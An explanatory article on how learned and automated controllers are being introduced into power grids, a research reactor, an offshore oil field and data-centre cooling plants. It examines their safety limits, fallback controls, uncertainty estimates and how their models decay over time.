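Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* cites a report that AI can predict medium- and long-term spot prices with 85% accuracy. Such claims need some care, because for a battery the order of the prices matters more than their level. Forecasting $100 instead of $120 for every evening hour would leave the charging schedule above unchanged, but a forecast that put the peak at four o'clock would lose most of the profit.

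It is hard to establish how much capacity is traded this way. Totals for installed batteries include some that human traders bid for and others that only stand by for emergencies. China's virtual power plants, which pool small resources such as batteries, car chargers and air conditioning for the grid to call on together, could adjust up to 20.428 GW at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). But that is the amount operators could call on, and some of it involves no automated trading. Eco-Business describes a virtual power plant that responded to a forecast cold snap by telling a manufacturer to use less power.

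Cars may add to the total. At a charging station in Chengdu, drivers earned 2 or 3 yuan (roughly 30 or 40 US cents) per kWh this summer for feeding power back at peak times. A supervisor there told Xinhua that once such chargers join a virtual power plant, AI will schedule them around the range and battery level each driver sets. These limits are useful because if a driver asks for 60%, the scheduler can't leave the car with less.

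### Forecasts and schedules for the next day

Some power stations take hours to start, so planners have to decide today which of them will run tomorrow. AI suits this work because machine learning is good at predicting sunshine, wind, river flow and demand, and people have time to review the results.

The largest example in Xinhua's account is the Yalong River company's 10 GW base of hydropower, wind and solar in Sichuan, where an AI platform introduced in July handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. Duan Tong, who directs hydrological information at the company's control center, says forecasting river inflow and planning operations takes about 10 minutes with the model, instead of one to two hours. The model has also raised forecast accuracy by around 5%.

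The old procedure included revising the forecast and validating the plan, so part of the time saved may have been time people spent checking. Less checking might be fine for a routine day's schedule with a reservoir half full, but it would matter more before a flood. "Handles dispatch" can also mean anything from drafting a schedule to sending it to the turbines, and a buyer of such a platform should ask which it does.

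### What dispatchers still decide

Dispatchers in the control room handle the work that falls between the automatic functions and the next day's schedule. They watch alarms, reroute power around overloaded equipment and order switches opened for repairs. Several Chinese grid companies use AI in this work, mostly to advise the dispatchers.

In August, on Hangzhou's 24th hot day in a row, an alert warned that a 220 kV substation could overload. The shift leader, Mo Yajun, typed the problem into the company's AI system, Guangqing, which produced a map of the load and a plan for supplying the district by other routes. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) reports that Mo's team bases its orders on such plans, which saves at least half an hour compared with working them out by hand. Guangqing also stores how 505 substations and 9,517 lines connect, so it can trace every route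 that supplies a given factory.

The company says dispatching has become more than three times as efficient and its ability to supply power has risen by 18.2%. The half hour is easier to believe, because dispatchers can observe it directly. Supply capacity also depends on lines and transformers, so some of the 18.2% may have little to do with software. Hangzhou's demand peaked at 24.85 GW this summer, more than all of China's virtual power plants combined could adjust.

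In Pinghu, also in Zhejiang province, an assistant called Qihang cut the time dispatchers spend looking up information by 30%, a dispatcher told China Daily (2025). Critical operations became over 40% more efficient.

Shenzhen's Lingxi goes further by filtering what dispatchers see. The local network produces 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. One dispatcher told Science and Technology Daily that the number on his screen had fallen from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. Lingxi also checks the written orders for switching operations in a little over ten seconds, a task that took a person about half an hour.

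Filtering alarms is a closed-loop decision about the dispatcher's attention rather than advice, because the dispatcher can't overrule the system about a signal that never appears. If Lingxi hides 700 signals a day from one desk, and one in 10,000 of those should have been shown, that desk misses something about once every two weeks. Without filtering, a tired person looking at 750 signals will also overlook some. The grid company says that filtering reduces this risk, which may well be true. A regular audit of a random sample of the hidden signals would show whether it is.

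Humans remain involved partly for legal reasons. Dialogue Earth quotes an expert, Gao, who says that current Chinese legislation cannot assign responsibility for errors made by AI tools. Gao says that because of this, and because the grid puts reliability first, companies can't make full use of AI for dispatch and mostly use it to assist decisions. A dispatcher who signs an order can be held responsible for it, whether or not signing it improves the order.

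### A gas plant and a research reactor

Automation can cover more of the job inside power plants. In December 2025, China Huaneng Group commissioned a system in Shanghai that runs gas-fired units from start-up to shutdown without human intervention, according to CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025). Such a system doesn't have to use machine learning, because fixed sequences can start a turbine, connect it to the grid and stop it.

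A test on a very small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana did involve learning. The reactor, PUR-1, produces about as much power as 10 microwave ovens use, according to Purdue's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). In July, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team had adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho in real time. Computers there calculated how far to move an auxiliary rod, and the link to the reactor ran partly through a cloud service in Virginia.

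The team did this in two stages. An ordinary digital control loop made the first adjustments. AI was used only in the second stage, when the team added a reinforcement learning model, running in software that simulates the reactor's physics, to smooth out small fluctuations in power. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the demonstration.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a test rig in the reactor pool with its own motor, sensors and controller. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link. Commands can go only to the rig, where they move a rod containing indium foil that slightly changes the number of neutrons. This is presumably the auxiliary rod used in July. If so, the AI had no way to send commands to the reactor's own three control rods.

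Theos and colleagues also had to make the software fast enough to complete the loop from measurement to command in less than a second. Encrypted communication uses about 0.39 seconds of that. Detailed simulations of the reactor core take hours, so the software uses faster approximations. If measurements go missing, a filter estimates the reactor's state from a model until they return.

The reactor's license adds limits that do not depend on the software. They come from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License*:

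- Power may not exceed 12 kW, and the reactor must shut itself down at that level or below.
- It must also shut down if power is rising by 15% per second, and must start reducing power automatically at 8%.
- Movable experiments may together change the reactivity by at most 0.003, meaning that each generation of neutrons could become about 0.3% larger or smaller than the last.

The auxiliary rod probably counts as a movable experiment. According to the license documents, moving experiments of the maximum size would raise power by less than 12% per second, enough to trigger the automatic reduction but not an emergency shutdown. At 12% per second, power would climb from 10 kW to the 12 kW limit in under two seconds, and the shutdown rods must then reach the bottom within one second. The water next to the fuel would not begin to boil until about 98.6 kW. So the people writing the safety case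 can assume that the AI makes the worst move available to it.

People were almost certainly present too. Whenever the reactor is not secured, the license requires a licensed operator in the reactor room, a second person at the facility, and a senior operator within 30 minutes or 15 miles.

The test shows that reinforcement learning can make small adjustments to a real reactor's power from another state. It is weak evidence that the method can run a reactor, because the announcement gives no duration and no measure of how steady the power was. Stylianos Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, hopes that staff in one control room will eventually monitor several small reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away. Those reactors would need larger control movements, and it would be much harder to make every possible movement harmless.

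### Yggdrasil

The Norwegian oil company Aker BP plans to run an offshore field, Yggdrasil, from land. The field lies more than 150 km out in the North Sea and holds about 800 million barrels of oil equivalent. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the project, writes in POWER that two of its three platforms, Hugin B and Munin, will normally be unmanned and that the third, Hugin A, may be empty for periods.

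None of this is producing yet. Today Aker BP runs an older platform, Ivar Aasen, from a control room in Trondheim and calls it Norway's first manned offshore installation under remote control, according to Offshore's *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management*. The company has shown that it can move the control room ashore, but people still work on the platform.

Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* reports that Yggdrasil's connection to Norway's power grid is live and that the field is still due to start up in 2027. The upper part of Hugin B left the shipyard only this summer. After start-up, a control room in Stavanger should be able to start the field's processing facilities, run them and bring them to a safe state without manual work offshore, according to Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations*.

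This is remote operation rather than autonomy, because an operator in Stavanger still decides whether to open a valve on Munin, just as an operator on Munin would. Aker BP says AI agents will work from the first day on planning and on deciding when equipment needs maintenance, but it calls a high degree of autonomy a long-term ambition. Koch describes a similar division, in which AI advises planners and operators, and people keep the final authority. His goal is a "one-button start-up" of the field, where one misstep can lose up to a week of production.

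Such a start-up depends on automated sequences that open valves and start pumps in exactly the right order. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, audited the onshore control project in May and found four non-conformities (Havtil, 2026). They concerned how the company qualifies automated sequences, the emergency disconnect function, the use of analysis in decisions, and employees' part in digital projects. Havtil asked for a response by the end of August, and Aker BP has time to fix the problems before start-up. But the findings concern conventional automation, which has to work before a learned system can safely control it.

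Crews will also have to visit the platforms. Aker BP's operations director, quoted by the ship designer Ulstein, describes campaigns in which crews will cross a gangway from a vessel to work on Munin. The gangway is also their main escape route while they are on board. "Unmanned" means that nobody lives on the platform, and Aker BP has arranged its shipping for these visits.

### Why learned control reached cooling and process units first

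Reinforcement learning already runs the butadiene tower in Yokkaichi, and learned controllers adjust cooling in buildings, but nothing comparable seems to run a large transmission grid. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers rarely train such systems on real equipment. They do so mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, while work on grids mostly uses simulations.

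Part of the explanation is mathematical. Guaranteeing that the grid will be in a safe state after a controller acts is much harder than preventing the controller from setting a generator above its maximum output, because voltages and flows on thousands of lines depend nonlinearly on all the equipment at once. The Yokkaichi controller had a simpler task, with only two valves to adjust and one liquid level to hold.

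Reinforcement learning often deals with limits by charging a penalty for breaking them. In one voltage-control method that Su and colleagues describe, each point on the network should stay within 5% of its normal voltage, and the penalty adds up the excesses:

penalty = sum over all points of max(|voltage − 1| − 0.05, 0)

where 1 stands for normal voltage. If three points are at 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08, only the last is outside the range, and the penalty is 0.03. Suppose the controller's score counts that penalty 100 times over, so the violation costs 3 points. A move that saves 4 points' worth of energy still comes out ahead. Training can raise the weight until violations become rare, but this encourages safe behavior without guaranteeing it.

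Other methods correct an unsafe action before it reaches the equipment by replacing it with the nearest one that satisfies every limit. In theory this guarantees that the limits are met, but the guarantee depends on how accurately a model predicts what each action will do, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold on a real network.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a cooling controller fails, the building warms up over minutes or hours, a conventional controller takes over, and the owner who chose the AI bears the loss. A bad instruction to a transmission grid can trip one line, overload the next and black out people who had no say in using the AI.

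AI may also bring smaller gains on the grid than at Yokkaichi, where it only had to outperform adjustment by hand. Grid operators already use optimization software to choose the cheapest combination of power stations within the network's limits, and a learned controller has to outperform that software.

### How fast to go

The case for moving faster starts in the control room, where nobody can read 30,000 alarms a day and each new battery or solar farm adds equipment to coordinate. Su and colleagues note that renewables and storage also require more computation, while a trained neural network produces its answer quickly. If self-healing restores power in 1.5 minutes and manual switching takes 30, requiring manual switching leaves people without power for 28.5 minutes longer. Human approval may also add little safety if a dispatcher in a heat wave has no time to do anything but accept every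 plan.

The reasons for caution are rare events and shared errors. Ten years of training data may not include a night when two large power stations failed during an ice storm. Copies of one program can also all make the same mistake. If 100 batteries of 50 MW each switch from charging to discharging because of the same bad forecast, the swing is 10 GW. Market rules and fixed limits should prevent much of that, since the market operator decides which bids to accept, but they have to be designed to do so.

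On balance, the evidence seems to favor moving faster with batteries, chargers and local networks than with the bulk grid. Purdue's approach of working out the worst thing the AI could do through the equipment it controls, then checking that fixed protection can cope, is a good model. Engineers can do this for one battery or a single 10 kV cable. A national transmission grid has an enormous number of possible combinations, so a learned system there should probably stay in advisory mode for longer. Grid companies could use that time to record how often dispatchers change its plans and whether the changes improved them.

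## Handing a process over to a learned controller

Before a learned controller can run a plant, the owner needs a method for choosing its actions, a list of things it must never do, tests of its model, and a way to switch back to the old controls. Cooling plants provide the best examples, because Google and its partners have published their method in far more detail than any refinery has.

A large cooling plant chills water and pumps it through a building, where the water picks up heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, remove the heat from the water, and cooling towers release it to the outside air. The plant can often meet the same demand in several ways, such as running one chiller hard or two gently, and some of these use much less electricity than others.

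### Google's move from advice to control

Google started in advisory mode, as ENEOS Materials later did with its butadiene tower. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built neural networks that recommended settings for data center cooling. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) bases its 40% figure on a test at a live site, where engineers switched the recommendations on and off. This amounted to a 15% cut in overhead, all the electricity a data center uses for anything other than computing.

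The operators found the advice useful but tiring. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, recount that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was in closed-loop mode at several data centers. Every five minutes it took in readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the site. Google surrounded it with eight safety mechanisms:

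- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
- Two systems check the chosen action. The cloud software compares it with limits that operators wrote, and the site's own control system then compares it with a separate set.
- The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looks for any breach of the safety limits.
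- After a breach, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, so that equipment doesn't jump to new settings.
- The old rules remain available as a backup.
- An operator can override the AI at any time.

Most of the items on this list are for removing the AI from the control loop without causing harm. Only the confidence estimate and the double check are meant to stop a bad action before it happens.

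Google reported an average saving of around 30%, up from 12% when closed-loop control began nine months earlier, and credited the growing amount of training data. The baseline was the plants' performance before AI control, so other improvements made since then could account for part of the saving. The published curve also shows a trailing twelve-month average. If most of the twelve months counted at launch came before closed-loop control, some of the rise came from those months dropping out of the average. On the other hand, Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range for safety, which reduced the savings.

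### What Google runs now

Those announcements are eight and ten years old. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centers and that Google had begun to offer a similar service to cloud customers. The most recent first-hand account is Google's May 2025 podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*. Pellerzi, a distinguished engineer at the company, says that machine learning has helped run the cooling plants for several years. It uses weather forecasts as well as sensor readings, and may start turning down a chiller based on the weather expected two hours later.

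Pellerzi recalls savings of between 15% and 40%, but stresses that this isn't his specialty. The 2016 announcement gave the same two figures, so he may be remembering it and not a newer measurement. He is a better source on staffing, since he works on the buildings themselves. He says Google's data centers have large crews on site and "it's still humans that are fixing things".

Cutting cooling energy by a further 30% would now save Google a smaller share of its electricity than it would save most companies. According to Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, its data centers used 9 watts of overhead for every 100 watts of computing in 2025, against an industry average of 54. Even if all of that overhead were cooling, a 30% cut would save Google about 2.5% of its total electricity, and the average operator about 10.5%. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns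 that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. It also notes that the industry still cites Google's 40% figure.

Former Google engineers have applied the approach to liquid-cooled AI data centers. Their company, Phaidra (2026), announced in March that a reinforcement learning agent had reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned PID control. When thousands of chips start work at once, a PID controller reacts only after the coolant has warmed, three to five minutes later. Phaidra's agent monitors the computers' power draw and acts within 10 seconds. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the power reading, which engineers could also feed to a conventional controller. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending the agents across its liquid-cooled fleet.

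### How BCOOLER picks its next move

Google's 2018 post leaves out most of the algorithm. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm for a closely related system, BCOOLER. DeepMind and Google tested BCOOLER at two commercial sites with Trane, a supplier of building controls. At each site, it took over the job of an existing rule-based controller, which switched equipment on and off and chose setpoints, and left the lower-level control loops in place.

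Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a controller on a simulator, as was done at Yokkaichi. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, so BCOOLER had to learn from the plants' records. Every five minutes, BCOOLER went through the following steps.

1. It reads 50 observations, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. The engineers picked these from 176 available readings.
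2. It lists possible actions. An action is a complete set of 12 settings: seven continuous ones, such as a water temperature or a pump flow, and five that say how many chillers, towers or pumps to run. Four trial values for each continuous setting would already give about 7 million combinations. The software discards combinations that break a fixed limit as it builds the list, and keeps roughly 100,000. Most are close to the current settings, with a few bigger jumps.
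3. Ten neural networks predict what each action would do. Every network takes in the 50 observations and 12 settings, and predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. It also predicts the highest or lowest value that each of 24 restricted readings will reach in that time.
4. It removes every action that seems likely to push a reading past its limit.
5. It picks the remaining action with the best combination of low energy use and low uncertainty.
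6. It sends the action to the building's control system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the action before passing it on.

All of this has to happen within a minute, which is enough time for about a million predictions (ten networks each scoring 100,000 actions) but not for a much longer list of actions.

The networks never agree exactly, and BCOOLER treats the standard deviation of their ten predictions as its uncertainty. For a reading with an upper limit, it keeps an action only if

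predicted reading + *α* × uncertainty of the reading ≤ limit

and among the actions that pass, it normally picks the one with the lowest

predicted energy + *α* × uncertainty of the energy

The weight *α* was 1 in the trials.

Suppose the water leaving the plant must not rise above 10 °C, and only three actions are available.

| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°C) | Temperature plus uncertainty | Power plus uncertainty | Outcome |
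|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 9.2 ± 1.0 | 10.2 | Not needed | Rejected |
| B | 510 ± 30 | 8.0 ± 1.0 | 9.0 | 540 | Passes, but scores worse than C |
| C | 520 ± 5 | 8.0 ± 1.0 | 9.0 | 525 | Chosen |

The software chooses C, which has the highest predicted energy use of the three actions. A has the lowest and would probably have stayed under 10 °C, but its margin was too small to pass the temperature check. B has a lower predicted energy use than C, but the networks disagree more about it. At a weight of 0.5, A would pass the check at 9.7 °C and be chosen with a score of 505. The weight determines how much extra electricity the plant uses to be cautious. A weight of 1 is only moderately cautious, because an action that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six if the errors followed a bell curve with the stated spread.

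BCOOLER explores about 5% of the time, or 14 times a day. It still removes the risky actions, but it adds the uncertainty to each remaining action's score as a bonus instead of a penalty, then picks one at random, favoring higher scores. In the example, with the published settings, it would pick B about 59% of the time and C 41%. Trying B does little harm and shows whether the networks that predicted low energy use were right.

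The results help train the next day's model. Fifteen minutes after each action, the plant's records contain the actual average power and peak temperature, which together make one training example. A day yields about 300 examples. BCOOLER retrains every day on all the data collected so far, whether or not anything has changed, while other systems retrain only when there are signs that the model is getting worse.

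*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's own data centers, on the grounds that their controller might be a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe the two algorithms as similar. The distinction between reinforcement learning and predictive control is small here anyway, because BCOOLER, with a horizon of 15 minutes, behaves much like a model predictive controller whose model is a set of neural networks.

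### Writing down 83 limits

Luo and colleagues considered penalizing BCOOLER for breaking a limit, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. A facility manager can easily tell that the water is too warm, but may not know how many kilowatt-hours the penalty should be when it is one degree too warm for ten minutes.

BCOOLER operated under two kinds of limit. The 59 limits on actions apply to the settings it chooses, such as the lowest temperature it may request from a chiller. Software can check these settings before sending them, so it can guarantee that the limits are met. The 24 limits on observations apply to how the plant responds, for example that the supply water stays below about 7 °C. BCOOLER meets these only if its networks predict the response correctly, and the weather can make those predictions wrong. The site accepted occasional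 small violations of these limits.

Nobody had written these limits down before, because the managers had never needed them in mathematical form. Some depended on values a manager had picked, and one was a formula with several nested minimums and maximums. Together, the limits sometimes left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and engineers had to trace which ones conflicted and ask Trane which ones the plant needed.

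Other limits were too strict but caused no obvious failure. The engineers found them by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller, which sometimes took sensible actions that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Any plant that hands over control will probably go through a similar process, which requires both the AI's developers and people who know the equipment.

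Luo and colleagues also wrote rules for how many chillers to run, one of the largest decisions, and left only shorter-term settings to the networks. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so whoever turns one off needs to know that the others can handle the load for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The order in which the chillers take turns, which changes only every few weeks, was also kept out of the networks.

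AI control was deliberately made harder to start than to stop. The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's output had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. The plant returned to the rule-based controller automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount or produced no action. Either the developers or Trane could switch BCOOLER off manually, after which Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

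### Models that ignored their own actions

The rule-based controllers had left less than a year of records to start from, and these showed little about the effects of other actions, because a fixed rule does the same thing whenever conditions are the same. If the rule always runs two pumps on hot days, a network can match the records well by predicting energy use from the weather alone. But BCOOLER has to predict what would happen with one pump, and such a network would predict the same energy use for one pump as for two.

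Luo and colleagues ran into this problem. Their early models often ignored the settings and predicted from the state of the plant alone. The usual measure of accuracy, average squared error on recorded data, didn't reveal it.

They caught it with tests that change one setting at a time. In the records, two chillers use more electricity than one at a light cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but less than one at 800 tons. A test takes a recorded moment when two chillers were running at a light load, changes only the number of chillers, from two to one, and checks how the prediction changes. If it stays the same, the model has not learned how running a second chiller affects electricity use.

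The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and careful analysis of the records. It then combined the tests into one score:

score = average of (|predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change)

Suppose switching off the second chiller should save 40 kW, but the model predicts 5 kW, and changes of this kind are typically around 50 kW. Dividing the 35 kW error by 50 kW gives 0.7, which is what this test contributes to the model's score. A perfect model would score 0. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

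The engineers fixed the models with two changes. First, they gave each group of predictions its own smaller set of inputs, so that a forecast of water flow, for example, depended mainly on the flow setpoint and a few nearby readings. They accepted that this sometimes reduced ordinary prediction accuracy. The models still failed to capture some relationships, including the effect of the condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. So the engineers also discarded the rule-based controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it, and trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER had been in control and trying different settings.

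Years of stored data may not be enough to train an AI to run a plant, because records of steady operation contain very little information about what would happen under other settings. A buyer should ask to see how a model responds when one setting changes, as well as how well it fits past data.

### The two live trials

One trial was at a university, where the plant cooled several campus buildings. The other was at a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily so that both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of use.

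The analysis removed the first two hours after each handover, because the previous controller's choices were still affecting the plant. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each group. If BCOOLER used 10% less energy in a group with 60 hours and 20% less in one with 20 hours, the overall saving would be 12.5%. This is much better evidence than Google's comparison with its own past performance, because savings due to cooler weather can't be mistaken for savings due to the controller.

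BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the observation limits about as often as the old controller. Some of the saving came from running the cooling towers to produce colder water, whose temperature the old rules had kept fixed. The towers used more power as a result, but the chillers used less. BCOOLER also learned to work around some miscalibrated sensors. The old controllers had been tuned before the trials, so the saving might have been larger compared with an average plant.

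The savings grew as the trials went on. Luo and colleagues suggest that this could be due to more training data, software fixes, or autumn weather that left more room to optimize, but they couldn't separate these explanations. They also didn't have time to test which parts of BCOOLER mattered. The trials fell between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER did best in cool weather with a light load. When it was hot and the equipment was near full capacity, there were fewer ways to optimize and BCOOLER saved less, so savings over a whole year could be lower in a hot climate.

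The alternating days are the bigger limitation for judging autonomy. BCOOLER was never meant to run for much longer than 24 hours at a stretch, compared with 35 days for the AI at Yokkaichi. If it tended to push the plant slowly into an awkward state over a week, the old controller's turn every other day would probably have hidden the problem. Dropping the two hours after each handover also excludes any drop in performance caused by the handover itself. That is fair for a controller that will run continuously, but less so for one that operators often switch off.

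Engineers also watched BCOOLER closely during the trials. They repaired faulty data, loosened limits and several times changed the software that carried its commands to the equipment. The plant sometimes switched from BCOOLER back to the old rules, but Luo and colleagues don't say how often.

Rawat classes the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, which seems right. The rest of the field hasn't supplied the missing long-term evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

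### How ten networks can be wrong together

BCOOLER's caution depends on its ten networks making different predictions in situations their training data doesn't cover. They often will, because each network starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. Training brings their predictions close together where data is plentiful, but where there is none, the predictions tend to spread out, and the penalty steers BCOOLER back to familiar actions.

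But the spread only measures disagreement, and all ten networks can be wrong together. They share the same design, inputs and training data, so anything misleading in these will tend to cause the same error in all of them. Suppose dirt has built up in a heat exchanger since the last training run, and an action that used to give a peak of 8 °C now gives 11 °C. If none of the 50 observations reflects the dirt, they look like the data the networks were trained on. The networks predict 8.0 ± 0.2 °C, the action passes the check at 8.2 °C, and the water reaches 11 °C, a degree over its limit. Retraining the next day would begin to correct the error, but only if somebody keeps the retraining going.

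The models that ignored their action inputs are probably a real example of the same weakness. If all ten networks learn that the number of pumps makes no difference, their predictions of the effect of switching one off will agree closely. Luo and colleagues found the fault through their one-setting tests and knowledge of the equipment, and don't mention any warning from the spread of the networks' predictions.

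Searching 100,000 actions makes matters worse. Suppose all ten networks share an error that makes them underestimate the energy use of one action in 10,000. About ten of the actions searched will have this error, and BCOOLER will pick them far more often than chance would, because it looks for the lowest predicted energy use. The uncertainty penalty doesn't prevent this, because the networks' predictions agree.

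The spread between the networks' predictions also leaves out chance events. Even a perfect model can't predict that a crowd will walk into the shopping center in ten minutes. With more data, the networks converge on predicting the average outcome, so the spread shrinks even though outcomes vary as much as before. The safety margin could therefore be thinner after years of steady operation than it was in the first month.

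Other researchers have raised similar concerns. Rawat cites work on MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans with a learned model. That work found systematic errors in this kind of model when conditions differed from its training, and Rawat calls a full solution an open problem. In Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*, Wangda Zuo, a professor of architectural engineering at Penn State, says that existing AI cooling options "cannot effectively react to unfamiliar situations". Zuo's team is developing an alternative and has tested it on a simulated data center, so the statement is a competitor's opinion rather than a measurement of BCOOLER.

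Adding more networks of the same kind would not help much. Networks with different inputs, or a simple physical model alongside the existing networks, might help because they would be less likely to make the same mistake. The parts of the system that don't use the networks offer more dependable protection. The fixed limits on actions hold however wrong the predictions are, and a measured violation triggers the return to the old rules. These protections still need an accurate thermometer and old rules that still suit the plant.

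## How a controller decays when its model is not updated

Model decay is the loss of accuracy or control quality when a plant changes and nobody refits its model. Most of the industrial evidence comes from model predictive control (MPC), which has been used much longer than learned controllers.

### What changes

The simplest cause of decay is fouling, the build-up of dirt or scale on equipment. *Best practices improve control system performance*, a 2006 article by David Shook in Oil & Gas Journal, says a fouled heat exchanger is enough to degrade an MPC model. A worn pump or valve has a similar effect. A large MPC contains hundreds of small models, each linking one input to one output, and Shook says diagnosing a problem can take days or even weeks.

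New feedstock changes the process even though the equipment stays the same. For example, if the raw material contains more of an impurity, the settings that gave a pure product last month may not give one today.

The owner's aims can also change. In Shook's example, a plant that could sell everything it made used its controller to maximize output. Demand then fell, and the owner wanted to minimize operating cost instead. The plant now runs at lower rates and is constrained by different limits, and its engineers probably never tested the controller under these conditions. The model may still be accurate for the old operating conditions, but the plant no longer runs under them.

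Finally, some conditions, such as a record cold spell, were missing from the training data. The model was never accurate for these, so it hasn't decayed, but the longer it runs, the more likely it is to encounter one.

A learned controller can itself push a system into conditions missing from its training data. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) describes a simulated controller for fluid flowing along a wall, in which a neural network estimated the flow from wall sensors. The network was accurate on recorded data. Once the controller acted on the network's estimates, the flow moved into states that the recordings didn't contain, and performance steadily declined. Retraining on data from the network's own time in control brought performance close to its original level. BCOOLER's engineers reached a similar conclusion about training data when they discarded the old controller's records.

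### Running close to the limit

Because MPC earns its money close to a plant's limits, it has little room for a wrong model.

Take a reactor that releases heat as it turns raw material into product. Cooling water removes the heat through a heat exchanger. The temperature must stay below 85 °C, so the controller aims for 84 °C. More feed means more product but also more heat, and the controller's model is

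temperature = 60 + 2*u*

where *u* is the feed in tonnes per hour. The controller sets *u* to 12, which the model says will give exactly 84 °C.

Over the next few months, dirt reduces the exchanger's heat transfer by about 9%. Each tonne of feed then raises the temperature by 2.2 °C instead of 2 °C, so the same 12 tonnes give 60 + 2.2 × 12 = 86.4 °C. How the controller responds depends on the thermometer.

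| Situation | Feed (tonnes/hour) | True temperature (°C) | Reading (°C) | Controller's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exchanger | 12 | 84.0 | 84.0 | None |
| Fouled, accurate thermometer | 12 | 86.4 | 86.4 | Cuts feed to 10.8 |
| After that correction | 10.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 | Raises feed slightly |
| Fouled, thermometer 2.4 °C low | 12 | 86.4 | 84.0 | None |

With an accurate thermometer, the controller finds an error of 2.4 °C. According to its model, removing that error takes 1.2 tonnes less feed. The result is 83.8 °C, a little too cold, because feed affects the temperature more than the model says. The next correction brings it to 84.02 °C. In general,

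new error = (1 − true gain ÷ model's gain) × old error

where the gain is the number of degrees per tonne. Here the bracket is −0.1, so each correction removes 90% of the error. The corrections only start to make things worse if the true gain is more than twice the model's.

Real fouling is gradual, so it is even easier to handle. If the gain rises from 2.0 to 2.2 over 200 days and the controller corrects itself daily, the temperature strays by about a hundredth of a degree a day. Feedback from a good sensor can therefore keep a plant with a stale model running well for a long time, if the plant runs steadily.

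Adding a constant correction to the model's predictions can fail when the controller makes larger changes. Suppose the fouled reactor runs at 5 tonnes per hour over the weekend. Its temperature is 71 °C but the model predicts 70 °C, so the controller adds 1 °C to every prediction. On Monday it returns to full production, calculating that 11.5 tonnes per hour will give 84 °C. The reactor reaches 85.3 °C and exceeds the limit, although the thermometer was accurate and the correction had worked all weekend. Only a new estimate of the gain would have prevented this.

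A thermometer that reads 2.4 °C low hides the problem completely. The screen shows 84 °C, exactly as predicted, and the controller has no reason to act. Retraining may not help either, since as long as the feed stays near 12 tonnes the records agree with the old model. (Misleading sensors have contributed to serious industrial accidents, so this isn't only a matter of lost product.)

A plant run more cautiously would have stayed below the temperature limit despite the same fouling. At a target of 80 °C, the feed would be 10 tonnes, and the fouled reactor would reach only 82 °C. The gain could rise by 25% before the temperature hit the limit, compared with about 4% at a target of 84 °C. But the plant would make a sixth less product, and the owner bought the optimizer to avoid that loss.

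### A stale model in a simulated gas plant

Many plants tolerate an outdated model less well than this reactor does because they respond nonlinearly to wear. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated a plant that separates methane from carbon dioxide, as is done to purify biogas. The gas passes through a bed of sorbent, a material that holds carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. A neural network predicts purity, output and energy use for any combination of five settings, such as the length of the feeding step. An optimizer then searches for the combination that yields the most methane at a purity of at least 90%.

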